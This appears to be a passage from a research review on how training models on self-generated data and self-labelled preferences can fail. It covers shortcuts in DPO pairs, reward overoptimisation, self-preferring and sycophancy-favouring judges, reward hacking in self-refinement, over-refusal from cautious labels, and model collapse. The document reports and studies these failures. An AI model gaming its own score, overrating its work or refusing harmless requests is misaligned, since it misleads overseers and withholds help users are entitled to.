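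The self-made examples do not seem to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues removed them from the teacher's data, the student's safety stayed about the same, but its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, fell from 72.7% to 64.6%.

Their pilot experiments also show that safety training can make a model less helpful even when the teacher isn't overtrained. When the teacher was the original model with the safety rules in its prompt, the student's safety win rate rose from 50% to 64.5%, but its helpfulness win rate fell from 50% to 25%, and its answers became short and formulaic. Changing the teacher affected helpfulness far more than changing how often the rules appeared. In a related test, removing the rules from 15% of the safety prompts raised helpfulness only from 21.4% to 22.2%, while switching to the two-pass SFT teacher raised it to 81.3%.

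SIGMA, SAO and the ContraSafe-VL preference stage all made a single pass over their training data, so exact repetition can't explain their drops in performance. But near-copies could have a similar effect, and the largest SIGMA dataset has up to 16 prompts from each scenario. The model for that dataset also trained for longer, with 200 updates, while the smallest dataset allows about 28 at 64 examples per update.

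### Low-value and wrong examples

Additional examples may also be worse than those already in the dataset, or wrong. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) derived the conditions under which training on a selected subset gives better results than training on the full dataset.

The analysis uses a model much simpler than a language model. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its true label is $\text{sign}(x^\top w_*)$, which is +1 or −1 depending on which side of a flat boundary the input lies. The training labels come from an imperfect generator, which uses a different boundary, $\text{sign}(x^\top w_g)$. A linear classifier learns from $n$ of these examples by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. The results hold in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow with their ratio fixed.

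The cosine $\rho$ of the angle between $w_g$ and $w_*$ measures the quality of the generator, whose error rate is

$$E = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \rho$$

A perfect generator has $\rho = 1$. If the two directions are 18 degrees apart, 10% of the labels are wrong.

A selector with its own direction, $w_o$, determines which examples are kept. Inputs far from its boundary, where $|x^\top w_o|$ is large, count as easy, and inputs near the boundary count as hard. In a second version of the model, the selector also drops every example whose label differs from the selector's prediction.

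Dohmatob and colleagues derive an exact formula for the classifier's error after selection. They find that when data is plentiful, the selector is almost perfect and the share of examples to keep is fixed, the best examples to keep depend on the generator. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the generator is also almost perfect, but keeping the easiest does if it makes mistakes.

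Hard examples are those close to the true boundary between classes. When correctly labelled, they are more informative than easy examples, which almost any reasonable classifier gets right and which therefore help little in locating the boundary. But the generator mislabels only inputs between its own boundary and the true one. Most of these are close to the true boundary, so the hard examples contain most of the wrong labels.

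Dohmatob and colleagues compared training on subsets of hard examples with training on the full dataset in four cases, combining a small or large dataset with a weak or strong generator. Discarding the easier examples lowered error only when the dataset was large and the generator was strong. In the other three cases, the full dataset gave the lowest error.

This is limited support for the idea that large datasets lower performance. The best subset of a dataset may improve as the dataset grows, without the full dataset getting worse, and experiments on dataset size usually add examples without selecting the hard ones. The theory does show a risk in filtering self-made data, because the correctness check removes nothing if the same boundary both labels and selects the examples ($w_o = w_g$). A language model that samples its answers at random can catch some of its own bad samples, but its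 consistent errors are harder for it to find.

In 15 simulated settings, the formula's predictions differed from the measured error by an average of 1.8%. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the selection rule on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using one model as both generator and selector. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. The researchers made proportionally more passes over smaller datasets to keep the number of updates constant. Most of the alignment experiments lack this control.

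The paper also applies the theory to mathematical reasoning in language models, where the evidence is thinner. In earlier work it cites, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected problems scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 53.3% for one fine-tuned on the full pool of 59,000. The competition has 30 questions, so the difference is one question. On the hardest AIME questions, models trained on larger datasets generally scored higher, from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million.

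Training on Guan and colleagues' filtered subset of PKU-SafeRLHF made the model much safer than training on the full dataset did. This is the best evidence in alignment that poor examples hold a model back, but safety still kept improving as the unfiltered dataset grew. In DataRx, however, the models became less safe as the proportion of BeaverTails examples grew.

### Shortcuts in preference pairs

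In a preference pair, the preferred answer may differ from the rejected one in length, layout or vocabulary as well as in safety. A model can then lower its DPO loss by learning the difference in style. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect in *More is Less* (2025) that this happens when the two answers come from different models.

The experiments used six models with seven or eight billion parameters, each first fine-tuned on 100,000 general and safety examples. The models were then trained with DPO on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, using answers from different sources. In one version, the model wrote several answers and a separate reward model picked the best and the worst. In another, the reward model chose from the answers of 11 models. In a third, GPT-4o's answer was always preferred and the trained model's own answer was always rejected.

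The table shows how often 100 harmful AdvBench requests succeeded. GPT-4o graded the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

| Model | Own answers, ranked | Answers from 11 models, ranked | GPT-4o preferred, own rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 30% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 5% | 52% |
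| Qwen-2-7B | 27% | 30% | 66% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 39% | 66% |

"More" in the paper's title refers to more source models, since the number of prompts never changes. When Wang and colleagues built the pairs from general prompts instead, the methods' averages over five standard tests differed by at most two points for any one model. Some scores on individual tests differed more. With pairs containing GPT-4o answers, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 47% for the original dataset, but its TruthfulQA score rose from 39% to 50%.

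The training loss supports the idea that the model learned a shortcut. When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers nearly perfectly. With the model's own ranked answers, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped.

The DPO formula shows why an easy cue would be harmful. Let $m$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss. The strength with which a pair pushes on $m$ is

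$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial m}\right| = \sigma(-m)$$

This weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.007 once $m$ reaches 5. If style alone brings a pair to that point, the pair has almost no further effect on training, even if the model has learned nothing about safety from it.

But Wang and colleagues could not find the cue. They paired preferred answers from the original dataset with rejected answers from the model, which gave an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, these differences are too small to mean much. Some other feature of style could still be responsible.

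Wrong labels may be a simpler explanation for part of the result, and may have contributed to the failure as much as shortcuts did. In the GPT-4o version, no one checked that the rejected answer was worse. The models had already had safety training, so some of the answers that DPO taught them to avoid may have been good refusals.

The first two columns allow a fairer comparison because a reward model ranked the answers in both. The model's own answers still did better for all six models, but their advantage shrinks to between 2 and 15 points, and for three models it is no more than three points. The result also depends on the grader. If any response without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success, the answers from 11 models did better for five of the six models and equally well for the sixth. GPT-4o's grading probably reflects real harm better than a search for phrases does.

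Across all the datasets, Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack rates when the classifier could separate the two answers moderately well, so greater similarity between the answers is not always better. If the classifier could hardly separate them, the pairs probably contained too little information about safety. This fits the PKU-SafeRLHF result.

### Optimising an imperfect score too far

Training usually optimises a score that stands in for what the developers want, such as a rating from a reward model or from the model itself. At first, both the score and the real quality improve. With stronger optimisation, the model increasingly finds answers that are rated too highly, and the real quality can fall while the score still rises. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

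Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller "proxy" models on its labels, and optimised a language model against the proxies. They measured the distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. When they picked the answer with the best proxy score out of $n$ samples, the true score closely followed

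$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the $d$ inside the brackets. Larger proxies and more labelled data made the problem less severe.

DPO has no separate reward model, but its labels still define a score that the model can overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for DPO and two related methods on a summarisation task. Quality sometimes began to fall before the model had finished one pass over the data, so overfitting through repeated passes can't explain those early declines.

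How much this matters for self-made data depends on the training method. Choosing the best of $n$ answers moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For the 16 answers per prompt in SIGMA, this limit is about 1.8, and even for 1,000 answers it is only 5.9. Adding prompts doesn't change it. SFT on selected answers therefore has a fixed target, although longer training can bring the model closer to it. DPO and reinforcement learning have no such built-in limit, so only settings such as $\beta$ and the length of training limit how far the model moves.

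SIGMA's reinforcement-learning version provides some evidence from a model that grades itself. The reward is normally the product of two grades the model gives itself, one based on its rubrics and one on the Model Spec. With the Spec grade alone, the AgentHarm harm score rose from the original model's 22.6 to 26.7, whereas with both grades it fell to 14.9. The Spec grade alone was evidently a poorer guide than the two together, but the rise above the original model is only about one standard error. Testing for overoptimisation would also require tracking the scores during training, because a reward that was unhelpful from the start could produce the same bad final result.

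SAO's second round looks more like overoptimisation, because it raised the raw win rate far more than the length-controlled one. However, the length-controlled rate did not fall, so this is not yet a loss of quality.

### When only the smaller model stops improving

The point at which more data stops helping can depend on the model, even when the data stays the same. The clearest example comes from medical question answering, not alignment. In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-235B to write questions and answers based on medical documents, then fine-tuned much smaller models on them, so no model was trained on its own output.

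The 8-billion-parameter model improved clearly with just 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On most tests it kept improving up to 25,000 or 30,000 examples, but at 40,000 its scores were flat or slightly lower. The 14-billion-parameter model gained more steadily on four of the tests and had its best overall results at 40,000, though its HealthBench score peaked earlier.

The last 10,000 examples can't have been useless or simply wrong, since the larger model gained from them. It may have had more room to absorb them, or it may have been less sensitive to errors. The pattern is surprising because Fan and colleagues had tuned the data to the smaller model. They trained another model to write instructions for the data generator and rewarded it when an example seemed likely to help the eight-billion-parameter model. Their measure of this, the influence score, is

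$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z'; \theta_i),\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is a test question used for tuning, and $\ell$ is the loss. $\Gamma$ is the direction of the weight update that $z$ causes, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in pass $i$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights after that pass. The score is high when training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. Like the learning kernel, it compares the effects of two examples on the same weights.

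Across random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 examples, the total influence score explained slightly more than half of the variation in the trained model's accuracy. Datasets of equal size can therefore differ considerably in value, and the number of examples at which a curve peaks is a poor guide to where it will peak for another dataset or model. The tuning questions came from the test portion of MedQA, which the size experiment also used as a test, so Fan and colleagues may overstate the gains on MedQA.

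### A test that would separate the causes

To tell the four causes apart, researchers would first need a drop in performance they can reproduce. Suppose a model trained with DPO on 40,000 of its own preference pairs is reliably less safe than one trained on 10,000. Researchers could then repeat the larger run, changing one thing at a time, and measure safety with a grader that was not used to make the data.

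| Change to the larger run | Cause that a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|
| Replace repeated and nearly identical examples with new ones, keeping the number of updates fixed | Too many passes over narrow data |
| Replace pairs that independent reviewers reject with the same number of pairs they accept | Low-value or wrong examples |
| Have one model rewrite both answers in every pair in the same style, without changing their content | Shortcuts |
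| Keep the data but relabel it with a more accurate judge | An imperfect score, or wrong labels |

To distinguish overfitting from overoptimisation, researchers could save versions of the model at different points in training and measure each version's DPO loss on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. If the model is memorising its examples, this loss should rise as training continues. If it has learned a shortcut, the loss should stay low even though safety is poor, because the same cue also works on the held-out pairs. Stopping training earlier would not distinguish the two problems, because it could help with both.

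Researchers could also have each saved version of the model write new answers for both the original judge and the independent grader to rate. If overoptimisation is the cause, the judge's ratings should keep rising while the independent grader's fall. Some runs would probably show more than one of these patterns, since a style cue or a consistent labelling error also makes the score imperfect.

Every version would need several training runs. With $k$ runs per version and plenty of test responses, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about $\sigma_{\text{run}}\sqrt{2/k}$. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the standard deviation between runs, is two points, a three-point drop exceeds two standard errors with four runs of each version. A one-point drop, which is larger than the ContraSafe-VL dip, would need 32 runs of each version to reach two standard errors.

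## Errors in labels that a model gives its own outputs

Some labelling errors are random. For example, a model that judges the same two answers twice may choose a different one each time. Other errors come from bias, a consistent preference for some feature that does not make an answer better. How much extra labels can help depends on which kind of error is present.

### Random flips and consistent leans

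Suppose every preference pair contains a helpful answer and a cautious one. Score a label +1 if it favours the helpful answer and −1 if it favours the cautious one, and let $\mu$ be the average score of correct labels. If the judge flips each label at random with probability $e$, the expected average becomes

$$(1-e)\,\mu + e\,(-\mu) = (1-2e)\,\mu$$

The signal shrinks but keeps its direction as long as $e$ is below one half. At the start of DPO training, when every pair has equal weight, reversing a random share $e$ of the labels multiplies the average gradient by the same factor, $1-2e$. Because sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of labels, detecting the weaker signal equally well takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many if the judge flips 20% of labels and 25 times as many if it flips 40%.

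A consistent bias in the labels adds a constant $b$, so their average tends towards $(1-2e)\,\mu + b$. Collecting more labels does not change $b$. If $b$ has the opposite sign to $(1-2e)\,\mu$ and is larger in magnitude, more labels only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

In this invented example, a model writes a helpful and a cautious answer to each of many ambiguous but harmless prompts, and careful reviewers would prefer the helpful answer in 60% of the pairs. One judge flips 20% of the labels at random. Another is always right when the cautious answer is better, but wrongly picks the cautious answer in a quarter of the pairs where the helpful one is better. The last two columns show the range in which the share of labels favouring the helpful answer would fall 95% of the time.

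| Judge (invented figures) | Wrong labels | Expected share favouring the helpful answer | Range, 1,000 pairs | Range, 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0% | 60% | 57.0–63.0% | 59.7–60.3% |
| Random flips | 20% | 56% | 52.9–59.1% | 55.7–56.3% |
| Leans towards caution | 15% | 45% | 41.9–48.1% | 44.7–45.3% |

The leaning judge makes fewer mistakes, but its labels favour the wrong kind of answer overall. Labelling 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000 makes the range ten times narrower but doesn't move it towards 60%. A model trained on these labels would learn to be too cautious with such prompts, and the judge's accuracy alone would not reveal this.

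Whether labelling errors consistently favour one kind of answer also depends on the order in which developers present the answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. If a judge picks a given answer with probability $p$ in either order, the two verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Random error alone therefore can't explain the result, and some of the judges must have been choosing by position. If developers always showed the cautious answer first, this habit would bias the labels for or against caution. Randomising the order turns the bias into random errors, which weaken the signal but don't favour either kind of answer.

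*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that repeated votes remedy only random instability, because a judge's bias affects every vote.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models judge answers from 4,000 contests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. For 23 pairs of models where people had a clear favourite, Han and Kim estimated how many labels each judge needed to pick the same favourite reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 labels for 22 of the 23 pairs, fewer than human voters often needed. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably pick people's favourite for 16 of the pairs, even with 100 labels.

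When GPT-6 Luna judged the same contests three times, all three verdicts matched in 81% of cases. Its disagreement with the voters was therefore largely consistent, which is why more labels helped so little. Going beyond 100 labels might still have corrected some of the failed pairs, and the voters' taste is an imperfect standard of quality.

### How researchers measure a lean

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested judges for bias by editing answers to change one feature at a time: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. Counting how often a judge picks long answers would not show a bias towards length, because long answers may also be more complete. For 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it again. The final pair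 consisted of these two rewrites, so a judge could not tell them apart by whether they had been rewritten.

Three people judged each pair. Skew measured how often a model preferred the answer with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate measured how often its choice conflicted with the human majority. A large skew is not necessarily an error. Models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure too, so the reward models' miscalibration rate on this feature was only about 15%. The rate exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the models' miscalibration rate was 39.4%.

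The study covered four reward models and three general models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The general models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, so a preference for its own work can't explain its choices.

The reward models' bias may come partly from their training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a slight preference compared with the models' strong preference for jargon in the edited pairs. Adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature lowered the average miscalibration modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

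### Self-preference and predictable text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used human votes from Chatbot Arena to measure self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 also chose its own answer 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 chose that answer only 42.5% of the time. The bias score is the difference between these rates, 0.52, and an unbiased judge would score zero.

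Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour text they find predictable. They used perplexity to measure predictability, and most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, most of these judges treated their own answers much like those from other sources. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so this preference would look like self-preference. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so they did not test the explanation on it.

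When a model labels a pair of answers that it wrote itself, a bias towards its own writing favours neither, but a bias towards predictable text would still favour the more typical answer, which could be a stock refusal.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Models that performed a task well also tended to judge answers to it well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On mathematics problems that only one of two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer.

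When the model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, the model still chose its own 86% of the time. A strong model's preference for its own answers can therefore be mostly justified and still lead it to mislabel the few it gets wrong.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned whether such errors depend on authorship. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. They replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with one from another model that had lost to the same competitor, and compared the probabilities the judge gave to each answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this control.

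On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. But on news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than it favoured those of other models. The results for open-ended tasks are less certain than those for mathematics and code, because the researchers relied on other language models to decide which answer was better.

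Wrong labels do the same harm in training whether they come from self-preference or lack of skill, but the remedies differ. Disguising who wrote an answer might reduce self-preference, but it would not help a judge that cannot solve the problem. Having the judge reason before its verdict might help with both, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found that, once they added their control, the effects were inconsistent and included increases in Qwen models.

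Clear grading criteria don't reliably prevent the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about whether an answer met a requirement, then checked the verdicts with code. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, since its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. GPT-5's own failures may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty.

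On a test of following simple instructions, only two of the 12 judges showed statistically significant self-preference. On medical conversations, where a panel of models supplied the reference verdicts, GPT-5 judged its own outputs too favorably, while Llama 4 Maverick judged its own outputs more harshly than those of other models. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

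*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. The study compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

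These figures are not a fair ranking of the judges. The other models placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias of 0.97 places is close to the maximum possible. The figures also compare each judge only with other models, because the doctors' review is unfinished, so a judge that ranks its own answer higher than the others do could sometimes be right.

Showing the authors' names reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so the models were probably responding to the text itself. Identity can still matter in other settings. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o favoured the name GPT when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and Gemini when the prompt identified it as Gemini. The models were associating words rather than grading answers,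 so these results are weak evidence about preference labels.

### Revising answers without training

A model's errors in judging its own outputs can grow even when its weights stay the same. In self-refinement, a model is prompted to write an answer, criticise it and revise it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran this loop for ten revisions with six models and kept a revision only if the model scored it above the previous version. They defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score.

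One example is a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation −11, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). After two revisions that changed little but the wording, the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's score had risen to 0.

For most of the translation experiments, the researchers estimated the true score with an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference. They also had one graduate student rate 50 translations per model, before and after the ten revisions. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations got no better, although they did become more fluent according to another automatic measure.

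The rule for keeping revisions explains some of this growth. If a model's scores contain random errors, keeping only the higher-scoring version selects the ones it has overrated. The same happens when a model picks the best of several answers. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 points with one sample to 20.9 when it chose the best of 32. If the errors were purely random, the chosen answers would be overrated but would still tend to be better than average, whereas if the errors systematically favor some kinds of answer, the chosen ones may not be better at all.

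The same models improved their translations over successive revisions when an outside tool with access to a reference translation gave them more accurate feedback on the location, type and severity of each error. They could make useful corrections but often could not find their own errors.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a model revised 23 college application essays five times, acting as both writer and judge. Three people rated each version without seeing the other versions. GPT-3.5's ratings of its own revisions rose and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last revision. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but the human ratings rose in the later versions.

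A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay alone, gave ratings close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the conversation and not just from using GPT-3.5 as a judge. The inflation was larger when the writer and judge both saw the last three versions than when both saw only one. When they saw different numbers of versions, the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the writer and judge to misinterpret the grading criteria in the same way. This is a good reason to judge training answers in a fresh prompt, without the discussion that produced them.

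These models are all several generations old. Newer ones can revise well using their own feedback, as SIGMA's model did when it corrected its own training tasks, though its checks were more specific than a general score. The results of Ansari and colleagues show that self-preference persists in current models.

### When a model's own labels work better

An outside judge is not always better. In SAO, training Gemma on its own labels produced a higher win rate than training it on GPT-4o's labels. A model may be good at comparing its own answers, especially on tasks it performs well, as Chen and colleagues found for tasks with checkable answers. Its own labels may also be easier for it to learn from.

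But another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, measured the win rates in that comparison. If Gemma and Qwen both favor certain features, training on Gemma's labels would teach it to write answers that Qwen rates higher, even if people would not find them better. Agreement between judges can't rule this out. In 2,351 contests where judges from three companies all picked a winner, Han and Kim found that all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Each contest had only one human vote, so unusual voters probably account for some of the excess.

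Researchers could test whether Gemma's advantage comes from accuracy or shared taste by asking people to judge the pairs that Gemma and GPT-4o labelled differently, without showing them either label. If the advantage comes from accuracy, reviewers should agree with Gemma more often than with GPT-4o. The model trained on Gemma's labels should also do better than the one trained on GPT-4o's when people grade their answers or code checks them. If the advantage comes from shared taste, it should shrink or disappear in those tests but remain when Qwen is the grader.

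Another way to test for self-preference is to use pairs of equally good answers, where an unbiased judge would favour neither. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built such pairs by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers out of ten, and treated average scores within 0.25 points as equal. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs written by other models. More capable models were often no less biased. Asking judges to compare answers separately on several aspects of quality reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

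The same kind of pairs would show whether Gemma and Qwen tend to choose the same answer when neither is better. People should decide which pairs are equal in quality, because scores from language models could reflect the same preference that the test is meant to detect. In Yang and colleagues' study, human experts agreed with the automatic classification in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

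A bias towards caution would be easier to detect, since XSTest already supplies harmless prompts. Researchers could have a model write a helpful answer and a refusal for each prompt, discard pairs whose helpful answer contains mistakes, and ask the model to label the better response in each remaining pair, shown in random order. Each refusal it labelled as better would be the kind of error that trains models to over-refuse.

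## Repeated training on a model's own outputs

In the simplest loop, a model writes text, the next model is trained to imitate it, and that model writes the text for the following round. No judge selects among the outputs, so a trait can grow only if the imitation itself distorts it. Each round can start from the previous round's weights (continual training) or from the same original model (restarted training). In restarted training, only the data carries over between rounds.

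### What copying does by chance

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) introduced the concept of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe an early stage, in which a model loses rare content, and a later stage, in which its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and usually vary much less.

A normal distribution refitted to its own samples shows why. Suppose the current model is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It produces $n$ numbers, and the next model takes their average $\bar{x}$ as its mean and their average squared distance from $\bar{x}$ as its variance. The squared distances from $\mu$ add up to $n\sigma^2$ on average. Measuring from $\bar{x}$ instead lowers the sum by $n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$, which is $\sigma^2$ on average, so the new variance has the expected value

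$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \frac{n\sigma^2 - \sigma^2}{n} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

After $k$ rounds, the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^k$ times the original. With $n = 100$, it falls to about 61% of the original after 50 rounds. Most chains lose more than that, because a few chains with high variance raise the average. Half of all chains end with less than about 36% of the original variance.

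Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the expected value of the variance estimate, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in each chain still shrinks to zero, although the average over all chains stays constant. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance.

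The collapse is slow when the samples are large. Suresh and colleagues find that with $n$ examples per round, the standard deviation takes roughly $n$ rounds to approach zero, so five rounds with thousands of examples each would barely change it. If the sample size varies, with $n_i$ examples in round $i$, the expected variance after many rounds depends on the product of the factors $1 - 1/n_i$, which stays above zero only if the sum of the $1/n_i$ is finite. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the variance itself, not just its expected value, follows this rule. The variance survives indefinitely only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

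A trait may appear in a share $p$ of a model's responses. If each new model copies the share it finds in $n$ responses from the previous one, the expected share stays at $p$, but chance moves the actual share up or down each round until it reaches zero or one and stays there. A trait that starts at 20% eventually disappears in 80% of chains of models and takes over in the other 20%. By contrast, a rule that favours outputs with the trait multiplies the trait's odds every round.

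Rare content is the most likely to disappear. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with $\lambda$ occurrences in the original data has a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$ of still being present after $k$ rounds. After ten rounds, this lower bound is about 10% for a word that occurred once, 63% for one that occurred ten times, and above 99.9% for one that occurred 100 times.

These calculations cover only the error from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error that more data would not remove. The model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may distort what the model learns. Either one can shift the model in the same direction every round.

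Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, and trained the next model on the continuations. The model trained on real data had a perplexity of 34 on real text, and the later models' perplexity was higher. By the fifth round, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something translated into more than 100 languages. However, some of the damage may come from generating text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random.

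### When a bias stays stable

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) explains why bias amplification depends so much on how a model produces its outputs. Suppose a dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in some photographs distinguishes the two. A model that always chooses the most probable label will label everyone in those photographs a nurse, while one that samples its labels will choose "nurse" two-thirds of the time, which keeps the original proportion.

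Their condition for stability is consistent calibration: the bias in the model's outputs must stay within a small error $\delta$ of the bias in its training data, however the labels in that data are distributed. If each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model, the bias can then never exceed the original human bias by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Let $b$ be the extra bias once the loop has settled. A share $k/(m+k)$ of the training data carries that bias, and training adds $\delta$, so $b = \frac{k}{m+k}\,b + \delta$. Solving for $b$ gives the limit, which is $2\delta$ when the model labels half of the new data and $5\delta$ when it labels 80%. With no human labels there is no limit, so the theorem does not bound the bias of a model that trains only on its own outputs.

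Taori and Hashimoto tested whether an image model's gender bias grows when it is repeatedly trained partly on its own labels. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity and the people in it. They started with 20,000 images, added 5,000 per round and retrained the model from scratch each time. For activities where women made up 20% to 40% of the people, the predicted female share fell below 10% within 16 rounds. For activities where women made up about 70%, the predicted share reached 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and 95% when the model labelled half of them.

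Most of that second increase came from the first model, which was trained only on human labels and already predicted women 90% of the time. The 16 rounds of feedback added just five to seven points. The initial error of 20 points was too large for the theorem to give a useful bound, since even the smaller limit of $2\delta$ would allow the share to exceed 100%. In an easier task, where half of all images showed dogs, the predicted share of dogs rose by less than one point in 90 rounds.

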